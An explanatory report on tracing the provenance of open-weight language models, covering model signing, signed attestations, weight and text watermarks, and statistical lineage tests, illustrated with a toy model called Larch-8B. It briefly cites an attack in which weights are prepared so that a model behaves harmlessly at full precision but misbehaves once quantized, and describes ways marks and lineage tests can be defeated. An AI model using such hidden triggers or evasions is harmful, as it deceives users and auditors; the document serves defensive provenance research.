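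The log keeps a rogue employee from secretly releasing models in the company's name. Sigstore says it prevents such releases, but the employee's signature would still be valid. The signature would appear publicly in the log, and the company would find it if it watched the log for its own identity. In *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the description of the signing tool, Sigstore asks signers to do this and mentions a program for automatic monitoring that was still under development.

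The log also gives Larch's maker some evidence against a person who deletes `model.sig` and renames the model. If he publishes the files unchanged, the company can produce its own signature and an earlier log entry for the same hashes. If he changes even one weight, the hashes will no longer match and this evidence won't work.

Short-lived certificates remove the problem of stolen keys, but an attacker who takes over the company's GitHub account can still sign model files in the company's name for as long as he has access. Users also depend on GitHub and Sigstore to link keys to the right identities. Companies that don't want to rely on the public Sigstore service, or to record each internal model in a public log, can run a private Sigstore or use ordinary certificates.

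### Signing a quantized Larch

Someone quantizes Larch-8B to four bits and uploads the result with the company's signature file. Verification fails because the quantized weights have the toy hash 460, while the manifest lists 250.

The uploader therefore has to sign the new version himself, as the Coalition asks. Suppose that his folder contains the quantized weights (460), the original licence (87) and a new model card (905), which gives a root hash of 662. He signs two claims:

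- release 662 consists of exactly these files;
- he made release 662 from release 832 by four-bit quantization with a named version of a named tool.

The hospital's engineer can check his signature on both claims and the hashes of the files she received. She can then look up release 832 and confirm that Larch's maker signed it. The Coalition calls this signature chaining and puts it at the second of three maturity levels, after basic integrity and before policies that act on structured claims.

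Each link in the chain shows who made a claim, but the engineer still has to believe the uploader's claim that 662 came from 832. The company at the top of the chain hasn't vouched for his work. If the quantization tool gives identical output each time, she can ask someone with a larger computer to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. The company could also publish and sign the common quantized versions itself, and most laptop users then wouldn't need a chain. Both solutions work less well for fine-tuned versions, because repeating the training is expensive and often gives slightly different numbers, and a company can't anticipate what others will train.

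The chain also depends on uploaders choosing to take part. They have to sign the model and name its parent, and many already leave the similar base-model field on Hugging Face empty. If an uploader signs only the integrity claim, the model passes verification without showing which model it came from.

Two other proposals describe the link to the parent in more detail. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for its signed records of where photographs and videos came from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these records to models. A model's record is stored in a separate file that contains the hash of each model file and lists the model's "ingredients". A fine-tuned Larch and an adapter each have two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The guidance also recommends records for intermediate stages of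 training, so that later releases can point to the stage they share.

C2PA has a ready-made field for one usage condition, which the OMS signature lacks. A developer can use it to mark training other models on Larch's outputs as allowed, constrained or not allowed. However, the guidance has no section on merging or quantization, and it leaves both model cards and combinations of several models to future work. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions C2PA records as a possible alternative to the in-toto statement but considers them more elaborate than a plain model signature needs. C2PA's main specification is now at version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) published in January.

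*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), the other proposal, has much less standing. It is an Internet-Draft by one author from a small company, and anyone may submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under its own terms, it should be cited only as work in progress, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

Its design is still the most complete chain on offer. Sharif wants a signed record for the training data, the weights, the quantized copy, the deployment on a server and every single output, each containing the hash of the record before it. The training record summarizes its documents with the same kind of tree of paired hashes that Sigstore's log uses. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, about 24 hashes would prove that a given text was in the training data. Larch's maker couldn't use the tree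 to prove that it left out the texts on pathogens, because the draft provides no proofs of absence.

For a quantized model, Sharif's record contains the hashes of both versions and, for each layer, the largest difference and the mean squared difference between the original and rounded weights. Larch's four sample weights are 0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08, and rounding changes them by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. The largest difference is therefore 0.03 and the mean squared difference is 0.00065. If somebody had replaced 0.33 with 0.9, the largest difference would be 0.57, and a user could reject the file.

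This check would catch crude substitutions. But users who have both versions can calculate the differences without a record, while those with only the quantized version must trust the signer's figures. The draft cites research on an attack in which models look harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantized, which succeeded in 88.7 per cent of cases. If the attacker has prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour, the rounding differences may look normal.

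### Licences and test results

When OMS appeared in June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues said they planned to add space for custom fields to the signature and to include training data sources, hardware and "compliance attributes". The tool had reached version 1.0 that April (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Version 1.1.1 followed on 10 October and was still the latest in May 2026. In its description, the developers say they intend to store and sign model-card information "in the future". Red Hat released its build of the tool as a technology preview in April 2026, with the same sentence in the description (PyPI, 2026).

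A company can already sign its licence and test results. If it puts the licence text and the model card in the model folder, the manifest covers them like any other file, so replacing the licence causes a mismatch. A program still can't read the licence from the signature, which contains only the file's name and hash.

The company can also sign a separate statement, such as a CycloneDX bill of materials with a licence field, and tie it to the model by the root hash. In late 2025, a contributor to the project who writes as ralphbean argued in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that this arrangement should be permanent. The contributor argued that the signature should cover only the model files, and that training history, components and test results should go in separate signed statements. This is one contributor's position, but it differs from the richer signature that OpenSSF had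 announced a few months earlier.

The argument for separate statements is that claims about a model accumulate. ralphbean's companion proposal, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, follows a model from its producer to a hub, then to a company's security team, internal registry and quality team. Each adds a signed statement, preferably as a new line in one shared file. If the producer's original signature covered that file, the first addition would invalidate the signature.

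The same proposal allows the security team to drop earlier statements as it sees fit. A user can guard against this by requiring, for example, that every model have a safety test signed by a particular laboratory. This works only for records she knows to expect, not for an unfavourable result she has never heard of. If the outside laboratory's 88 is dropped along the way and the company's 94 remains, every signature she checks will still be valid.

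Signed licence declarations can help a willing user screen models automatically. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, set up a group of servers without internet access to inspect each model before loading it. The model must come from an approved internal store, carry the operator's signature, and have a signed CycloneDX bill of materials that declares the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. The servers refused a model with a valid signature because its bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL. Mikhalev tests the set-up every day with seven programs, one that the servers should admit and six with planted faults, such as a missing signature or a stranger's key. In October 2026 the servers admitted the first and refused each of the others for the right reason.

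The hospital could use the same kind of rule to reject any model without a signed safety score of at least 90. In Mikhalev's set-up, though, the operator signs the bill of materials, so the servers enforce the operator's reading of the licence. If the hospital copied "MIT" from a wrong label on a model hub, the signatures would still be valid and its servers would load the model.

### Who signs and who checks

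NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own hub. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each model just before publishing it and that signed versions show a badge. Users can verify a download with NVIDIA's public certificate and the OpenSSF tool. One of the models with a badge is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Since the check uses NVIDIA's certificate, it confirms only that NVIDIA published those files, not that Meta did.

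HiddenLayer wrote in 2025 that Google was testing a prototype with Kaggle, a hub that Google owns. According to ralphbean, Hugging Face didn't sign the model files it received in late 2025, and the project planned to persuade it to do so. In 2023, Google had planned for hubs to put a badge on signed models and for common software libraries to sign each model when saving it and check it when loading it. When version 1.0 launched, Sigstore still described such connections as something the new tool would make possible.

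Critics can therefore fairly say that few people check signatures. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, counted 1,584 downloads of the signing tool in a week in the spring of 2026, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. The download count is only a rough guide, because one installation can verify thousands of models and automated systems may download the tool repeatedly.

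Supporters answer that checking shouldn't depend on individuals. A hub can verify each upload, and a server can verify each model before running it, without users having to do anything. With Sigstore, users can run the check themselves or rely on the hub's badge. Those who rely on the badge lose some of the protection, because an attacker who controls the hub can display a badge on an altered model.

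Automatic checks also make errors in the tool more serious. Sigstore's *Releases* records that in version 1.0, when verification failed on the command line, the tool could also print that verification had passed and report success to the program that called it. A person might have noticed the contradictory messages, but an automated system would have loaded the model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault.

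A rule against unsigned models would currently exclude most of what Hugging Face offers, because so few developers sign. An organisation can avoid this by signing models itself. The hospital's security team would examine Larch-8B once, sign the approved files with the hospital's key, and set the servers to load only models with that signature. This protects patients against any later change to the files, whether or not Larch's maker ever signed them. The hospital still relies on its own first inspection to establish where the model came from.

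## The case for watermarks in the parameters

Signatures and labels both depend on somebody passing them on, and a signature stops matching as soon as the weights change. The argument for watermarks is that every way of making a derivative except distillation starts from the original model's parameters. A signal in Larch-8B's parameters would therefore reach all three new models made by fine-tuning, quantizing and merging it, without anyone filling in a field.

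The company would have to embed the watermark before it runs its safety test and signs the release, because embedding it changes the weights, which changes their hash and could change the test score.

### Writing bits into a layer

The first attempt to mark a neural network came from Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, who worked with a small image classifier. Training normally adjusts the weights w to reduce an error E₀(w). They added a penalty:

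E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E_R is large when the weights fail to spell out the chosen bits, and λ, which they set to 0.01, controls how much this counts. The developer draws a secret grid of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, he multiplies each weight by the matching number in row j and adds up the products. A sum of zero or more means 1, and a negative sum means 0. The penalty compares these sums with the wanted bits bⱼ:

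E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ))

The four sample weights from Larch are 0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08. If the secret row for one bit is 2, −1, −1, 1, the sum is 0.24 − 0.07 − 0.33 + 0.08 = −0.08, so the bit reads 0. This makes y 0.48, and if the company wants a 1, the penalty is 0.73. Training might move the weights to 0.14, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.09, which raises the sum to 0.01 and makes the bit read 1. The penalty is still 0.69, so training would keep pushing the sum up. The company needs the sum to be further above zero because rounding these four weights to tenths changes it to −0.1 and flips the bit back to 0.

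Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into one layer of an image classifier. Each bit depended on 576 averages taken over the layer's filters, so small changes to single weights could largely cancel out. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test images, against 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. All 256 bits survived further training, even on a different set of images. They also survived the removal of 65 per cent of the layer's weights, and removing 80 per cent made only two bits wrong.

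Writing the mark into a finished network without also training the network on its task worked badly, raising the test error to 10.57 per cent for a mark that could be read without errors. Normal training can reach many equally good solutions, and the penalty only has to steer it towards one that contains the mark's bits.

### How much a mark can hold

Suppose the company gives Larch a 64-bit identifier. Fine-tuning and rounding will corrupt some bits, so the company accepts a match with up to 10 errors. An unmarked model gives 64 more or less random bits. About 184 billion strings differ from the identifier in at most 10 places (C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)), out of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible strings. An unmarked model therefore matches by chance about once in 100 million tries.

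This figure is for comparing one model with one identifier. If a registry compares an unknown model with two million entries, roughly the number of models on Hugging Face, the chance of at least one accidental match is about 2 per cent. Allowing at most five errors reduces that chance to about one in a million, but the registry would miss more damaged marks. The registry would also need the secret projections, so the hospital's engineer could not read the mark herself as she can read a label.

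An identifier tolerates errors because only a tiny fraction of the possible strings are in use. Plain text lacks this redundancy, so with 10 wrong bits in every 64, an eight-bit character comes through intact only about one time in four. A licence of 10,000 characters would take 80,000 bits, plus more for error correction. Uchida and colleagues tried up to 2,048 bits and found that the penalty or the test error rose once there were more bits than averaged weights. Larch's layers are far larger, so a licence might fit in theory, but nobody could correct it after release. A short identifier that points to a registry entry avoids this problem because the company can edit the entry.

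### Secret inputs with agreed answers

Reading bits from a layer requires the suspect's weights, and a firm running a renamed Larch on its own server is unlikely to hand them over. A mark in the model's behaviour avoids this problem. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and trained image classifiers to learn these labels along with their ordinary task. The marked classifiers gave the assigned label for all 100 images. An unmarked classifier with ten possible labels matched 7 per cent, and one with a hundred possible labels matched 1 per cent.

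An accused firm could object that anyone can search a finished model for 100 images it happens to mislabel and call them secret. Adi and colleagues therefore have the developer publish commitments in advance, on a time-stamped public record. A commitment hides an image and its label until the developer reveals them, and the developer can't change either one in the meantime. After a public reveal, anyone who has seen the images can train the model to stop giving those labels. The developer therefore needs a trusted judge, a new batch of images for each check, or a more complex proof that doesn't reveal the images.

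The watermark survived four kinds of fine-tuning almost intact when the secret images were part of training from the start, but when Adi and colleagues added it to an already trained network, replacing the output layer and retraining the whole network weakened it badly.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models. The method trains a model to answer ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The prompts are built from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and each is followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". Adding five ordinary instructions for each secret prompt brought the training set to 60 examples, and marking a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one GPU.

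The team marked eleven models and then fine-tuned them as a user might, on roughly 45,000 to 219,000 training examples. How well the secret survived depended heavily on how they had planted it:

- Training all the weights on the bare prompts left 32 to 44 per cent of the secrets working in ten of the models, and 78 per cent in the eleventh.
- Wording the prompts as a chat, and training only on the answer, did much better. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset every secret still worked, and in the twelfth three-quarters did.
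- A third variant changed only the embedding table, the grid that turns tokens into numbers, and used a small secret adapter. It scored 100 per cent on all eleven models.

The perfect score needs careful interpretation because the test uses only the embedding table from the suspect's weights. The developer puts that table into his own copy of the original model, together with the adapter, so he needs access to the suspect's weights. If the suspect offers only a remote service, the developer can use the chat-style prompts instead.

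The agreed answer can be any text, so Larch's answer could be its registry number. The method also lets successive developers add their own secrets. The maker of the customer-service version could plant a second prompt, and a later user's model might then respond to both prompts.

### A random shift and a solved equation

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a watermark without training. It adds a small random number to every weight in one layer, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The list of these numbers, ξ, is the secret key.

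To test a text, the developer calculates how much a slight increase in each of those weights would raise the log-probability of the text under the original model. This list is the gradient, g. If the shifted model wrote the text, the shifts will tend to have favoured it, so ξ and g will tend to point the same way. The test score measures this:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the sum of the position-by-position products of ξ and g, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If σ = 0.01 and the key is 0.01, −0.02, 0 and 0.01, Larch's four weights become 0.13, 0.05, 0.33 and 0.09. If a text has the gradient 3, −4, 0, 0, the sum is 0.11, the length is 5, and ψ is 0.11 / (0.01 × 5) = 2.2. For any text independent of the key, ψ follows the standard bell curve, so it is 2.2 or more about 1.4 per cent of the time.

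That guarantee is the method's best feature. It holds whether a person, another company's model or the unmarked Larch wrote the text, so the developer can choose the false-positive rate in advance instead of estimating it from samples. But he needs to keep the original weights, and the test works better on long texts than on short ones.

*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also needs no training and keeps the evidence in the weights. Attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, multiplies two grids of weights, and only their product affects the result. If one number is 2 and its partner is 3, someone can change them to 4 and 1.5 and the product is still 6. The method ties the watermark to such products, called invariants, so the watermark survives this kind of rewriting.

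The developer picks 50 tokens and solves equations for some of the numbers in their rows of the embedding table, so that combining the rows with the invariants gives roughly zero. For example, if the invariants are 1 and −2 and the first weight is 0.12, the second weight must change from 0.07 to 0.06. A secret shuffle of the numbers is the key. To check a suspect model, the developer recalculates the invariants and counts the places where the secret shuffle gives a result nearer to zero than most random shuffles do. On the loosest settings that Guo and colleagues used, the secret shuffle must rank in the best 30 per cent in at least 30 of the 50 places. An unmarked model would pass about once in 100,000 tries if the places are independent, as the researchers assume. Stricter settings make such false matches far rarer.

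Guo and colleagues report that the mark withstood fine-tuning, pruning and quantization on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their method also allows a different key for each recipient, which would suit early copies given to business partners. One such copy of a Mistral model leaked in 2024, and a separate key for each partner could have identified the source. Separate keys don't help with a public download, because everybody receives the same file.

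### Marks on the model and marks on its text

These methods leave evidence in different places, and so differ in what a checker must obtain from the suspect.

| Method | Where the evidence is | What the checker needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projection of a layer | Weights | Weights |
| Secret images or prompts | Answers to those inputs | Access to the running model |
| Secret prompts with an adapter | Embedding table | Weights |
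| Solved equations | Embedding table and attention weights | Weights |
| Random shift | Any text of reasonable length | Text |

GaussMark differs from the other schemes because Block and colleagues say they want to mark the generated text "instead of the model itself". They put the key in the weights only so that ordinary software will produce marked text. Much recent work on open-weight models, including *MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenStamp* (2026), has the same aim.

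Many of these marks begin as a program that biases the choice of tokens. In a common design, a secret rule uses the preceding token to select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the program makes green tokens a little more likely. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones, and only about one such text in a thousand contains 70 or more. To move the bias into the weights, the developer trains a copy of the model to imitate the biased output until the copy produces extra green tokens whatever software runs it.

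A model trained to imitate a biasing program learns the program's fixed rule only in part. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting drop in detection on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a scale on which 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. The biasing program scored 0.99, and the model trained to imitate it scored 0.84. The paper's method, OpenMark, adjusts the rule and the model together, so that the detector tests for the pattern the model learned. It also estimates which change to the weights would weaken the mark most, and trains the model to be less sensitive to that change.

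### What ordinary changes do to the signal

Gloaguen and co-authors, in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), call a text watermark durable if it survives the usual modifications to a published model, which are quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues tested OpenMark and three earlier watermarks against all four modifications on the Llama model. The table gives the share of 200-token texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of unmarked texts.

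| Change to the marked model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Quantization to 8 bits (INT8) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pruning of half the weights (Wanda) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 300 steps | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 1,500 steps | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 0.39 | 0.30 |
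| Even merge with the unmarked original | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Rounding does little harm even though the planted shifts can be much smaller than the rounding step. If the step is 0.1, a shift of 0.01 leaves most weights at the same level. But about one weight in ten lies close enough below a boundary to jump a whole step, so the average shift across many weights is still 0.01. *OpenStamp* also reports high detection after both 4-bit and 8-bit quantization, for its own mark and for older ones.

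The method of rounding can matter more than the number of bits. With the stricter limit of 1 per cent false positives, *MarkTune* reports a fall from 0.964 to 0.754 after INT8 quantization. OpenMark also fell under INT8, from 0.92 to 0.77, but one 4-bit method left it at 0.91. The maker of Larch would need to test its mark on the quantized formats that laptop users download.

Fine-tuning damages text marks much more. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) planted a standard green-token mark in another Llama model and fine-tuned it on German or on maths. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, detection dropped from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on text in the language or subject used for fine-tuning, and to 28–40 per cent on other text.

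The secret chat prompts held up far better, probably because ordinary training data rarely contains anything like them. Customer-service chats, for example, don't include that mix of Chinese and Pokémon names, but training on any sentence from them affects a pattern that runs through all of the model's writing. An experiment by Xue and colleagues supports this explanation for the pattern's weakness. Their test mark collapsed after fine-tuning on plain text but survived fine-tuning on text that already had the green-token bias.

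Merging a marked model with an unmarked one weakens the mark. An equal merge halves every planted shift, so 0.01 becomes 0.005. Scharff and colleagues found that such a merge cut detection of GaussMark from about 89 per cent to 34 per cent. Merging is common, with more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

Their remedy is to simulate the merge during training. At each step they mix the current weights with the unmarked original in a random proportion, measure how well the mixture reproduces the mark, and adjust the current weights to improve the result. Under one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before any merge, the new mark was no easier to detect than the standard one (98.0 per cent against 98.7 per cent on English text), so the gain doesn't come from simply making the mark stronger.

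Many real merges also weaken the watermark less than a merge with the unmarked original does. Suppose two people fine-tune Larch, one on German and one on maths, and a third averages the results. Both fine-tuned models have the planted shift, so the average keeps it, while their other changes differ and partly cancel. In tests of this kind, the merged model was always easier to detect than either fine-tuned model with rehearsed training, but not reliably so with standard training. Scharff and colleagues also compared a single merge with the unmarked original to a chain of merges that left the same share of marked weights. The single merge weakened the watermark more in 93 per cent of settings, so developers can use it as an easy, fairly pessimistic test.

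### What marked text shows about a model

A detection rate of 0.37 is close to useless for deciding whether one essay came from Larch. But to find out which model a service runs, the company can collect as many answers as the service will give. From 100 answers, it would expect about 37 flags if the service runs a fine-tuned Larch with an OpenMark-style mark, and about 5 if it runs an unmarked model. An unmarked model would produce 20 or more flags in only about one of every ten million sets of 100 answers.

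This calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the false-positive rate of 5 per cent holds for the service's kind of text. The rate does vary between kinds of text. When Xue and colleagues set a detector to flag 1 per cent of human-written web text, it flagged 1.28 per cent of texts from the unmarked Llama and 0.82 per cent from another company's model. The rate might differ more for a service that writes only code or discharge letters, so the company should first run the detector on unmarked models doing the same job. GaussMark avoids most of this problem because its false-positive rate doesn't depend on the kind of text, though answers tested with a single key are not fully independent evidence.

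Different marked models are easy to tell apart. When Xue and colleagues marked three models separately, each model's detector flagged 91 to 92 per cent of that model's texts and at most 1.3 per cent of the texts from the other two.

Even a very clear result identifies only a pattern of writing, which a model can acquire without inheriting any weights. Developers plant such marks by training one model to imitate another's marked output, and a stranger who trains a new model on enough of Larch's answers may copy the mark by accident. This can help trace distillation, but the licence may treat a student model differently from a modified copy, and marked text alone can't distinguish them. Marked text could also come from a service that quietly forwards its users' questions to someone else's copy of Larch. A match in the weights, as with the secret projection or the solved equations, is better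 evidence that the suspect's file descends from Larch's.

Secret prompts fall in between. Another developer's model trained on Larch's ordinary answers is unlikely to learn a reply that Larch gives only to a jumble of rare tokens, so a correct reply is stronger evidence of inherited weights. However, it doesn't show how much of Larch remains in a merged model.

### The cost to the model

Every user of Larch would pay for the mark in quality, including those who would have credited the company anyway. For most methods the price is small:

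- The secret images of Adi and colleagues changed ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point, upwards on one dataset and downwards on the other.
- GaussMark lowered a Llama model's score on school maths problems from 63.0 to 61.1 per cent but slightly raised the scores of two other models. When a stronger model compared answers, it preferred the marked Llama's answer 45 per cent of the time, just below the range that Block and colleagues got by comparing the unmarked model with itself.
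- OpenMark raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a reference model finds the text, from 3.6 to 4.2. Accuracy on four benchmarks fell by at most 0.43 percentage points.

The worst losses came from careless planting. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, training all the weights on the bare secret prompts caused a severe drop on standard tests, apparently because the model had to memorise noise. The chat-style wording and training on the answer alone reduced the damage, but the model could still give the secret answer to prompts that resembled the secret ones. After one round of fine-tuning, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters did so for 36 per cent of such prompts, though never for normal prompts.

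Benchmarks of single answers may also understate how much a watermark degrades the performance of models that work in many steps. Xue and colleagues applied their watermark to a Llama model that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and using tools. Its accuracy fell by 8.4 per cent relative to the unmarked version, and the detector caught 82 per cent of the marked final answers.

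## The case for testing lineage from the weights

A lineage test compares two finished models without changing either, so it doesn't reduce the quality users get. Larch-8B's maker could test copies that left its servers years ago without a watermark, and an outsider with both sets of weights could run the test without either publisher's help. Outsiders have reason to do so because, as Casper and colleagues note, open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for harm.

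### How the order of hidden units reveals descent

Part of each layer in a language model turns its input into thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and then combines them into an output. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each layer. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their weights, does not change what the layer computes. The order of the units comes from the random numbers the developer started training with, and ordinary training methods treat every position alike. Two developers who start from separate random numbers therefore end up with unrelated orders. Fine-tuning adjusts the units' weights but leaves their order unchanged.

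Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this fact:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights, unit by unit.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model. The copy works identically, and training could just as easily have produced it.
3. Measure the distance from this copy to the second model.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and count how many versions of the first model, including the original, are at least as close to the second model as the original is.

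The p-value is that count divided by the number of versions. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is only one in a hundred.

Larch's four sample weights (0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08) can stand for four hidden units with one weight each. They have 24 possible orders.

| Compared with Larch | Weights | Sum of squared differences | Orders at least as close | p-value |
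|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Larch | 0.13, 0.07, 0.31, 0.08 | 0.0005 | 1 of 24 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated model | 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.02 | 0.0168 | 4 of 24 | 0.17 |

No reordering of Larch's weights comes as close to the fine-tuned version as the original order does. The unrelated model's largest weight is also in third place, by chance, but three other orders of Larch's weights would fit that model better than the original order.

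A real layer has far more orders than anyone could try. Zhu and colleagues drew 99 random shuffles, so the smallest p-value they could get this way was 0.01. Their faster version needs no shuffles. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and then checks whether the partners sit at the same positions:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within a pair. If Larch's four units pair with the suspect's units 1, 2, 3 and 4, r is 1. If they pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and r is 0. With thousands of units, even a small positive r is very unlikely to arise by chance. Combining layers can strengthen the evidence. For example, two layers with a p-value of 0.04 each give a combined p-value of about 0.01.

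Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the descendants, a mathematics model called Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The faster test also linked Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in 2024, to Meta's Llama 2. It found no link between two models the team had trained on the same data from different random starts.

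These p-values are valid as long as at least one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way. Larch's maker knows how it trained Larch, so it doesn't have to trust the suspect model's publisher.

However, the suspect must have the same shape as Larch, and anyone can spoil the match by shuffling a copied model's hidden units, which doesn't change its output. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to address this. In most current language models, two grids of weights feed each hidden unit, and a shuffle that preserves the output apparently has to reorder both grids in the same way. The second test pairs up the two models' hidden units using one grid, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the pairings agree. It offers no exact guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be, and its results on related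 pairs were almost zero. It also works between models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the team used the test to work out which layers Meta had kept.

### Comparing answers

If the suspect model runs on a remote server, a tester can see only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspect and its supposed parent the same short random prompts and count how often their first tokens agree. The raw count means little, because unrelated models agree on many tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one measure of output, Llama 2 was closer to the first Llama, which was trained independently, than to its own descendant Code Llama. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also count how often the suspect agrees with control models that are certainly not its ancestors. They report descent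 only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the customer-service model's first token matches Larch's on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 480. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear less than once in a billion tries.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 3,000 prompts each, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real matches, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were right. Using more prompts led to more wrong matches, because the test then picks up small but real differences in agreement that may come from similar training data rather than descent. For example, if a suspect agrees with Larch on 50 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 48 per cent, the p-value is 0.19 with 1,000 prompts but 0.002 with 10,000.

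The choice of controls matters just as much. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than one in ten reported matches were correct on the more varied of the two benchmarks. Testing a medical chatbot against Larch requires other medical models as controls, or similarities in subject matter will look like shared ancestry. A more basic problem is that models trained independently on similar data can behave more like each other than a model and its own derivative do, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*.

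### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues get around this by using the order in which the model saw its training data, which two developers would not share even if they used identical data. Language models remember text seen late in training slightly better than text seen earlier. The developer takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and correlates these probabilities with the texts' positions in the training run. Most developers shuffle their data before training. If the developer did so, the order is random, and an independent model can show a correlation only by chance, whatever data it was trained on, so the p-value is exact.

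The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero. The team tested more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with published training data, and got p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six. The method also worked in a simulation of a service that returns text without probabilities.

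The test also revealed an error in a published training record. According to its documentation, one widely studied Pythia model was trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset. The test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the developers had used the version with duplicates.

Only someone with the ordered training data can run this test, which rules out the hospital's engineer but not Larch's maker. Many companies keep their data secret for fear of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

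*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs the parent model's scores for possible next tokens, but only written answers from the suspect model. Like Nikolić and colleagues, *Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test.

### Cisco's kit and its definition of descent

The Model Provenance Kit, a free program from Cisco, compares two models or searches a database for a model's closest relatives. It first compares the models' architectures. If that is inconclusive, it computes five signals from the weights and combines them into a score from 0 to 1. These signals include how similar the models are in the geometry of their embedding tables, in the small layers that rescale numbers between the larger ones, and in a sample of weights compared directly. A score of 0.70 or more counts as a match. The kit ignores shared tokenizers because many independently trained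 models use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the kit misclassified four. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding the whole vocabulary.

Cisco defines which pairs of models count as related in its Model Provenance Constitution. Two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Each link can be further training, distillation, an exact copy, or a mechanical change such as quantization, pruning or merging. Sharing an architecture, tokenizer, training data or family name is not enough. Cisco treats unclear cases as independent because it considers a false accusation more harmful than a missed relationship.

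The first stage of the kit fits this definition poorly. Cisco says the program can class two models as related before loading any weights if their architecture specifications are identical. But the two models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different random starts had the same architecture and were independent by Cisco's own rule.

### Nemotron and Qwen

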